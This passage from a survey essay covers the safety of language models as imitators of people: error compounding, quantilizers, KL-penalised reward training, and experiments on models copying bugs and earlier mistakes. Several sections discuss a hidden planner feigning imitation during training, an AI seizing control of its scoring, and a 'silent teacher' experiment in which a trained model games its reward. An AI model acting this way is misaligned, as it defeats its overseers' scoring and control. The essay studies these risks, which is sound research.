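A perfect imitator of everyone's logs is exactly as safe as the typical technician in this situation, but 300 times as likely to fail as all writers are on average. The same model can therefore be correctly described as "as safe as people" or as far more dangerous than people, depending on which people it is compared with.

The guarantee from Cohen and colleagues compares the imitator with its own demonstrator in the same environment. If the plant gives the imitator a log with two shortcuts in it, the imitator is compared with a demonstrator who gets the same log. The guarantee therefore allows a comparison with the careful engineer if the developers chose that engineer as the demonstrator, and it could allow one with the typical technician if they recruited technicians at random. It doesn't allow a comparison with the average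 failure rate across all writers, which is low mainly because most logs are clean.

Choosing careful demonstrators is therefore not enough, because they also have to demonstrate what to do with bad material. Careful engineers mostly write careful logs, which contain little evidence of how they would continue someone else's falsified one. A cautious imitator would tend to ask for help when given a falsified log, but a language model has to extrapolate, and most of the similar logs in its training text have careless authors. Cohen's household has the same problem unless someone shows its members some falsified logs.

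### Careful people in unusual situations

Even a well-chosen person may not be careful in every situation. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter called shminux argued that people are fairly benign while they have little power over others, but that this changes quickly in unusual circumstances. The commenter suggested that many fast copies of a person, given a lot of power, might become a clique hostile to actual humans. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, shared this concern and called such cases "human safety problems".

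Cohen replied that a copy with no regard for human life would require an extreme error in modelling a person, and that smaller errors in copying people's values didn't seem world-ending. The operators would also control everything the copies saw, and could reward or punish them using almost no resources. Managing many merely human-level minds seemed to Cohen like an old political problem that people have solved before. Dai doubted that anyone had found a robust solution, and added that holding so much power might corrupt the operators' values.

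Cohen's replies are again mostly about catastrophe. Dai's objection is hard to avoid for ordinary failures, because it applies the point about rate in context to one person. A careful engineer fails more often at the end of a double shift, or when a manager threatens dismissal over a delay, and an accurate imitator will too if the prompt describes those conditions. A prompt can also describe conditions that no engineer has faced. The guarantee doesn't help in either case, because it is only that the imitator will do about as well as the demonstrator would.

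### Whether the copy stays human

Other critics doubt that training would produce a faithful copy. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in the same discussion that planning without limits is a simpler idea than planning as people do, with their shortcuts and restrictions. A neural network might suddenly discover planning first and learn the human limits only later. In between, it would be dangerous because it would plan better than people, for goals slightly different from theirs.

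Cohen answered that a Bayesian predictor would discard the unlimited planner almost immediately, because such a planner would try to take over the world and the people in the data never do. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, since neural networks are not Bayesian predictors. Cohen and Hutter later added that even very thorough human work, like spending hours on the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from a plan that starts with taking control of the planet. A training process that can find the better explanation nearby should move to it. This argument is convincing for the end of a long training run, but it applies less to a half-trained network, which is a good reason not to let one act.

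A hidden planner could survive training if it imitated people on purpose and waited. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such a planner could do in training is approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts people. Approving that output requires no planning, so further training should replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

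In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano worries about what "closest imitation" means when the copy can't do everything the original can. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot's best imitation by several natural measures is to fail every time. One such measure, the KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's, is log 20, or 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that a copycat will do only what we would do, and that we shouldn't want such a guarantee, because we want this robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

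Cohen responded that ordinary prediction minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the person to the imitator. The direction matters a lot for language models, because their training penalty is lowest when a failure that people commit 5% of the time gets a probability of 5%, however badly the model predicts the rest. But part of Christiano's problem returns when a program picks the text. Suppose a model can't tell which of fifty good continuations the author would write, and gives each a probability of 1.9%. The failure, at 5%, is the most likely continuation, so a program that always picked the most likely whole continuation would pick the failure every time.

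### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky objects to the word "imitator" because predicting what someone will write, errors included, can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore have abilities that no human author has, and the training task does not limit a model's improvement to the human level.

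This weakens any reassurance based on what humans can't do, but doesn't remove it. The superhuman factoring appears in the output because a person could write down the answer without working it out, and nobody can write a working plan for world domination that way. Yudkowsky has made a related remark that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that a planning routine needs a goal and a set of available actions, and that it produces only a plan. To predict an ambitious manager's next sentence, a model may work out which emails the manager would send without sending any of them.

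Several people who replied to Yudkowsky thought his post confused the training task with what training produces. One of them distinguished two meanings of "GPT" and argued that "simulator" is the right word for one of them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar complaint, arguing that an AI is a next-token predictor in the same sense that a person is a next-sensation predictor.

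For rare failures, it is useful to distinguish predicting what a person will do from doing it in their place. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that the technician will take a shortcut on Thursday. A supervisor could use that figure as a warning to inspect the plant. But if a program draws an entry from the model's probabilities and files it in the log, the model is imitating the technician, and it can produce a false record even though its prediction is just as accurate.

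### Whether a pure imitator can do new work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that imitation can copy what people know but doubts that it can copy how they learn. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, points out that working on a problem for months physically changes a person. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while it writes, so the model would have to reproduce the effects of months of learning using only the text in front of it.

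Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting several textbooks on the subject into its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't solve tricky problems that go beyond the books, because the ideas build on one another and the network has a limited number of layers to work through them for each token it produces. Byrnes thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because they would only add to the textbook material that the model has to make sense of from scratch at every token.

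A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model could write down an insight in a form that its early layers can absorb quickly, and then build on it. The notes would serve some of the purpose that changed weights serve in a person. Much valuable research may also need few new concepts, because the training text already supplies many. But the commenter was unsure that training on human text alone would teach a model to take such notes, and thought that reinforcement learning might. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the research that leading models produced in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because those models are not pure imitators.

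If Byrnes is right, the limits of a pure imitator make it both safer and less useful. Developers who want discoveries will then add another kind of learning, and we can no longer assume that the system will behave like a careful demonstrator. The usual remedy is to keep the new system close to a predictive model, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail.

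## Theory: what happens when an imitator acts many times or is trained towards a goal

An imitator that acts many times in a row can drift away from the people it copies, even without being trained towards a goal. Suppose the plant lets a language model keep the log for a month. Each entry becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a single wrong entry changes the prompt for every later entry.

### How one error leads to more

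Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many errors an imitator can make when one error leads to others. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the situations its demonstrator reaches, and let T be the number of steps in the task. The imitator makes Tε errors on average if errors don't lead to more errors, but can average as many as T²ε if they do. With an error rate of 0.001 and 20 steps, that is 0.02 errors per task in the first case and up to 0.4 in the second.

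The larger figure applies to a task in which every error happens at the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 20 steps then means a 2% chance of a wrong start, which ruins all 20 steps, so the expected number of bad steps is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some tasks reach this limit. But the chance that anything goes wrong is at most 2% whether or not errors spread, so spreading makes bad runs worse but not more frequent. That makes little difference if a single act does all the harm, as when a model discloses dangerous knowledge, but a lot if the harm takes a chain of bad acts.

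Ross and Bagnell blame unfamiliar situations, in which the imitator has nothing to copy. A language model has an additional problem, because people have written plenty of logs with errors in them and it can copy those. If a model follows the rates in the invented plant logs and records a shortcut with 19 entries still to write, it will record about 1.9 more on average, compared with about 0.013 if the log is clean at that point. More accurate imitation wouldn't help, because the model is already continuing the log just as those technicians would.

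Errors do much less damage if the demonstrator knows how to recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove a limit of uTε, where u is the most damage one error can do if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a careful engineer would put the log right within three entries, u is about 3 and the limit is 0.06. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches, so someone has to show it what to do there. In their method, DAgger, the imitator acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it got into. Those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. At the plant, it would mean giving careful engineers the logs that the model had spoiled and asking them for the next entry.

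### When length matters less

A 2024 theorem by Dylan Foster and colleagues is more encouraging, and it covers learners that train on the same logarithmic penalty as language models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it as follows. If the learner picks from N candidate models after seeing n complete demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

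D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how differently the imitator and the demonstrator spread their probability over whole texts. If every text gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's. With a million candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, D is about 0.019. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds for a log of 20 entries and for one of 2,000.

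For rare failures, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. At a distance of 0.019, a failure that occurs in one in a million of the demonstrators' texts could still occur in about one in 2,500 of the imitator's. The theorem also assumes that the prompts come from the same source as in training and that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly.

When Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption of an exact match, the error depends on length again. If the best candidate is only approximately right, next-token prediction can produce a squared distance larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. Constants aside, 0.0001 could become 0.1 over a thousand tokens. They prove that any training penalty that adds up token by token has this weakness. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but for one simple family of models they show, under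 a standard assumption from cryptography, that no fast algorithm can take full advantage of that information. No network of limited size can capture everything people write, so this less favourable result probably applies to real language models. However, it describes the worst case, and experiments are needed to measure how quickly errors spread in practice.

### Picking the best of an imitator's actions

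People who use an imitator often generate several answers and keep the one they like best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysed a version of this that she called a quantilizer. It ranks the imitator's possible actions by some score, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the imitator's, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015).

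If q is 0.01 and the imitator does something disastrous one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%, because discarding the other 99% makes them a hundred times as common. If none of them do, the quantilizer never takes them. The same limit applies to keeping the best of a hundred drafts, since the chance that at least one of the hundred is disastrous is at most one in 10,000.

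However, the one in a million has to be the rate in the given context. In the plant's log, the imitator records a shortcut 30% of the time, so a hundredfold limit rules out nothing, because a hundred times 30% is already more than 100%.

The protection also weakens if a quantilizer chooses again at every step. Suppose a disaster takes three actions in a row, each with a probability of 1%. The imitator takes all three one time in a million. If each action is the top-scoring 1% at its step, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% at each step takes all three every time. If it chose from the top 1% of whole plans instead, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated decisions, but it requires an assumption about how the harms of different decisions relate.

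The limit on harm is most useful when actions can turn out much worse than their score suggests but not much better. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that if hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning scored well but did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better at it than reinforcement learning. But only one of them, in a hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than it.

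### Training for a score

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection, because it changes the model's probabilities. Without any restraint, the ideal result would be a model that produces only its highest-scoring text. Developers therefore often include a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL(new model ‖ imitator),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible solution is

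new probability of a text = (1/Z) × imitator's probability × exp(score/λ),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with the score in place of the evidence. Reward training reweights what the imitator already does, and a text that the imitator would never write stays at zero.

Suppose a scoring program scores tidy logs higher, so an entry that records a shortcut gets one point more than a proper entry that shows an unfinished check. If shortcuts start at 0.1%, they end at about 0.3% with λ = 1, and at about 96% with λ = 0.1. If the score is unrelated to shortcuts, they stay at 0.1%. So reward training need not make a model less safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) derives an upper limit on how far KL-penalised training can move a model's safety score, and argues that training on tasks with checkable answers leaves the model's safety guardrails in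 place.

The formula describes the ideal end point, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't yet explain why the average score in published training runs rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The penalty is larger for rarer events, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. For an event with a probability of one in a billion under the imitator, the minimum penalties are as follows.

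| Probability after reward training | Minimum KL cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 1.7 nats |
| 50% | 9.7 nats |
| Near certainty | 20.7 nats |

Making the failure nearly certain takes a KL divergence of only log 10⁹, or about 0.01 nats per token over a text of 2,000 tokens. The top row is more worrying, because there the failure has become ten million times as common with a KL divergence of less than a sixth of a nat. The divergence is so small because it is an average over what the new model does, and the new model commits this failure only one time in a hundred.

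*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the corresponding guarantee. If the average KL divergence is κ, the share of answers that a judge labels harmful can change by at most √(κ/2). This limit is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats, and from 2 nats upwards it no longer restricts the change. The guarantee covers only the prompts included in the average. A change to the network that barely affects its answers to the training prompts adds almost nothing to κ, even if it greatly alters its answers to other prompts.

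### Close to the imitator but far from the people

These limits all apply to the distance between the new model and the imitator. Developers care more about the distance between the new model and the people the imitator was meant to copy, and Cohen and colleagues (2025) show that keeping the first distance small doesn't guarantee that the second is small.

Suppose an engineer never falsifies a record and an imitator does so 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the engineer to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. If reward training then changes nothing, the new model is 0 nats from the imitator. But the KL divergence from the new model to the engineer is infinite, because the model sometimes falsifies records, which the engineer never does.

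An imitator can have good reason to give such acts some probability. Suppose the plant installs a kind of alarm that appears in no log. The engineer will probably treat it like the other alarms. But the engineer may always have intended to do whatever earns the highest score once this alarm sounds. The logs so far fit both explanations equally well. A Bayesian imitator can give the ordinary explanation more probability because it is simpler, but it can't rule out the strange one.

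Cohen and colleagues make this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. The argument for their Theorem 1 is roughly as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and add an instruction to it. Once some new event E has happened, the program should search for a way of acting that scores above a chosen target v, and then act that way. The target can be anything below the best achievable score.
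2. The addition makes the program longer by Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits. K means the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the scoring rule, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the search code.
3. Until E happens, both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them. The altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
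4. After E, the imitator therefore gives at least that much weight to near-optimal scoring. A model trained on the score can adopt this behaviour at a KL cost of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 30 bits, it would use about 21 nats of the total allowance, the same as the one-in-a-billion event. A real search program would be far longer, but its length counts against the allowance only once, however long the model acts. If the addition took 2,000 bits, or about 1,390 nats, a total allowance that grows by 0.01 nats per token would cover it after about 140,000 tokens.

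More demonstrations hardly help, because the amount of training data doesn't appear in Δ. More data only raises the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

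The theorem shows that a model can reach very high scores while departing only slightly from the imitator. This is dangerous only if very high scores are bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that the score only approximates what the designers want, and that in some plausible settings the only way to keep it near its maximum permanently is to take control of the scoring. The danger would be smaller at a plant whose scoring rule rewarded only real inspections, but I doubt many scoring rules are that good.

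### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. They set up a conversation in which one copy of the model wrote a student's lines and another, which they trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. After each of the student's replies, a small program scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 256 tokens. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode, which the network's design made impossible to exceed. Cohen and colleagues chose a hard budget because an ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the score far outweighed the penalty, but with a stronger penalty the teacher never learned anything.

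The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence and then needed very little to keep it up. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts.

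| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

When episodes were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, the share of empty replies was about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the budget per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the KL divergence per token.

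The pattern resembles Wolf and colleagues' theorem, except that the initial evidence comes from reward training, which reinforces the first few silences. Those silences then serve as the prompt for later ones.

It is less certain that people would never fall silent like this. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would go this way. That seems right for conversations, but Mixtral learned from documents, which may include broken transcripts and blank forms, and it might be predicting those quite accurately. There were also few runs, three at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

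### From the ideal predictor to a real network

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm. But they argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises in it could also arise in neural networks as they get better at prediction. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they have roughly the same bias towards short programs as Solomonoff induction.

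Some of the argument carries over easily to real language models. They all leave some probability on acts that no demonstrator would choose, and reward training can raise it. The Mixtral experiment shows both. The theorem's more alarming claim is that the imitator already gives skilled pursuit of the score a usable share of its probability. The ideal predictor does this because it considers every possible program, including ones that contain a powerful planner. A network of fixed size may contain no such planner, and Falck and colleagues' results suggest that language models don't update as exact Bayesian learners anyway. The experiment doesn't settle whether language models do the same as the ideal predictor, because silence was a simple habit that happened to score well. Cohen and colleagues say that they have not confirmed the link between high scores and simplicity, and that both their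 base model and their training were too weak to show the full failure.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader questioned whether imitation is the weak point, arguing that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another reader replied that a system can extrapolate rewards further than normal behaviour. For example, people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without knowing in advance which steps towards it are normal. This reply is persuasive for the ambitious tasks that make reward training attractive, but less so for a plant log, where the normal steps are well known.

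A commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. A summary such as "the teacher said nothing" would presumably stand out, but the commenter noted that this would need testing.

### A safer reference

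Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but measuring the new model's distance from a different imitator, the cautious one from the previous section that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model stays on its list. The KL divergence from the new model to the demonstrator is therefore no larger than the divergence to the imitator, so a limit of 10 nats from the imitator also keeps the new model within 10 nats of the demonstrator. No finite limit allows the new model to do something the demonstrator would never do.

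A drawback is that the new model must sometimes stop and ask, because in some situations it may have no permissible action. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people.

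Other researchers have looked for less demanding ways to use a trusted reference. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that pursues its score almost all the time and hands over to a human mentor less and less often. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to calculate how far a new one may depart from it without exceeding a risk that the user has chosen. Unlike the cautious imitator, their method doesn't require the user to have found the right class of models. But it calibrates on a finite sample, and a few thousand cases contain very little information about a failure that happens once in a million.

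## Experiments on mistakes: copied, compounded or averaged away

Computer code is convenient for testing whether a flawed prompt leads to flawed output, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. OpenAI researchers gave programming problems to Codex, an early model the company had trained on public code. Some problems were preceded by correct example code and some by examples with subtle bugs. The buggy examples usually ran without errors but gave a wrong answer, for instance because a loop stopped one step too early. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and that the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

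Codex could write better code than it did after buggy examples, because the same model wrote better code after good ones. It also did worse with no examples than with good ones, so an ordinary prompt didn't bring out its full ability either. The buggy examples might have confused the model by being unusual, but OpenAI's researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such bugs. The larger models seem to have been better both at programming and at continuing a bad programmer's work.

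Prompts can also influence a model in much cruder ways. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put an unrelated problem, "solved" by a single useless line, before each of 164 short programming problems. Codex's success rate fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, 81% of its answers contained the useless line, compared with 4.5% when the prompt didn't include it. The results for a second model, CodeGen, were similar.

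Codex did worst after a standard marker for unfinished code (2.4%) and best after a line that prints "Hello world!" (10.6%). This is roughly what one would expect from an imitator, since a file whose first function is a placeholder may well contain more placeholders. Codex may therefore have made a reasonable prediction of an unfinished file, which didn't help users who wanted a finished one.

In another test, Jones and Steinhardt gave Codex a few lines of the correct solution followed by wrong ones. When they included at least one correct line, Codex reused a loop from the wrong lines in 32% to 61% of its answers. Most of these answers were not exact copies, and 3% to 11% of all answers worked despite containing the loop. They also used their method to find prompts that led Codex to delete files by mistake, which is harder to fix than a program that fails to run.

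### Places where programmers had already gone wrong

These tests used errors that researchers had planted. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used real ones. They collected 16,899 single-statement bugs in Java projects that someone had later fixed. They gave models the code that came before each bug and checked whether the continuation matched the bug, the fix or neither. The largest Codex model had these results:

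| Prompt | Known bug | Known fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 |
| Code and a comment generated from the fixed line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 |
| Code and a comment generated from the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 6,947 |

Given only the code, Codex repeated the programmer's bug in 26% of cases, about twice as often as it wrote the fix. Bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines of ordinary code. But the 26% isn't a fair estimate of the rate in context, because Jesse and colleagues chose places where they knew a programmer had made a mistake. It is still high if the bugs were one-off slips, because a good model should usually predict the correct statement. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI began collecting the training data, so Codex had probably either seen older copies of the code or learned a common habit.

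Codex also gave the bugs and the fixes similar probabilities, which makes it hard to remove the bugs by lowering the temperature. Adding comments to the prompt helped more. A comment generated from the fixed line reduced the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.03, though such a comment partly reveals the fix. A comment generated from the buggy line still reduced the ratio to about 1.6. Jesse and colleagues suggest that comments make the prompt look more like reliable, well-documented code. For most of the other models they tested, however, comments generated from the buggy line raised the ratio.

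Newer models repeat old bugs too. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. On average, a model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was right in 12.27% of these places, compared with 29.85% in ordinary code. Some of that difference may arise because people make mistakes where the code is difficult, but difficulty doesn't explain why 44.44% of the models' bugs matched the old bug exactly, or why 82.61% of GPT-4o's did.

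*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that all models write buggy code to some extent, and that the kinds of bugs can change considerably as models develop. Security flaws are the more serious version of the problem. OpenAI's researchers predicted in 2021 that Codex would continue insecure code with insecure code, however well it could write the secure kind. (Training a model on insecure code can have much broader effects than showing it some in a prompt, as experiments in the next section found.)

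### Falsehoods that many people believe

Language models make some mistakes without any hint in the prompt, because those mistakes are what people usually write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

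The largest GPT-3 did best, giving 58% truthful answers with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access scored 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. The larger models did better on questions of the same form that didn't involve misconceptions, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly and weren't misled by the wording of the questions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later survey of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as "unwanted imitation".

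Lin and colleagues designed the test to be hard. They first tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so the 58% is a poor measure of its general accuracy. But they also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token at each step, so the wrong answers weren't due to random sampling. Models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, did better but still scored well below the person.

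### A model's own errors as evidence

Wolf and colleagues' theorem and Ross and Bagnell's worst case both allow one error to lead to more, but neither predicts how strong the effect is in a real model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a task so simple that even small models can do a single step.

The prompt contains a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without showing any working. If every step succeeded with the same probability p, and a single error spoiled the run, half of all runs would still be free of errors after

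H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small improvement per step allows much longer tasks.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per step. The models got worse as the runs went on, because of either the growing length of the text or their own earlier errors.

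To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the model could score well without correcting the planted errors.

With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length harmed larger models much less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues think this happens because the models were trained to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation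 of a history full of errors contains more errors.

Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out their working before they answer. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so that each turn started afresh, which may have helped.

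Other remedies were less useful. Asking models without this training to think step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Rechecking used up space in the prompt, and some models made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but it is only possible when the task doesn't depend on older turns. Setting the temperature to zero barely changed the decline over successive turns.

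Adding up numbers is very different from most real work. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same problem in agents (models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) by reading records of failed runs annotated by other researchers. They judged that about 20% of the failures on a test of general assistant tasks looked similar, along with 33% on a shopping test and 48% in a simulated household. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it ran out of chances. These percentages are rough, because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion, and an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach.

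### What newer models do

Two studies from 2026 repeated the basic experiment on harder problems, and both found the effect in some reasoning models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer in the prompt, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. On 43 problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 39% of their accuracy when the wrong answer was presented as the user's and 37% when it was presented as their own. Gemini lost accuracy too, although it could reason before answering.

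Nam and colleagues then varied the number of mistakes, using three small open models and six sets of multiple-choice questions. One wrong reply lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. They also counted which wrong answers seven small models chose on difficult science questions with four options. After ten repetitions, the planted answer made up between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers, compared with about 33% if those were spread evenly. Nam and colleagues had picked the planted answer at random, so it wasn't a mistake the models were especially prone to. A model's earlier success rate on a question hardly predicted whether it would still answer it correctly after several wrong answers.

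In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. These are some of the models' success rates on 13 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
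| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few percentage points, and nothing on some of the other mathematics sets. Most of the open models lost 10% to 20%, and GPT-OSS-20B lost well over half of its successes. These losses seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning fixes the problem, but the tasks were different. The Qwen3 models could work out each total without looking at their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to read and check the wrong drafts.

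Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts still lowered accuracy on most tasks when the prompt said the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it. When the models found the error themselves, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy. In a puzzle that asks for a way to make 24 from four numbers, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without a draft. So the models were picking up the draft's approach as well as its answer.

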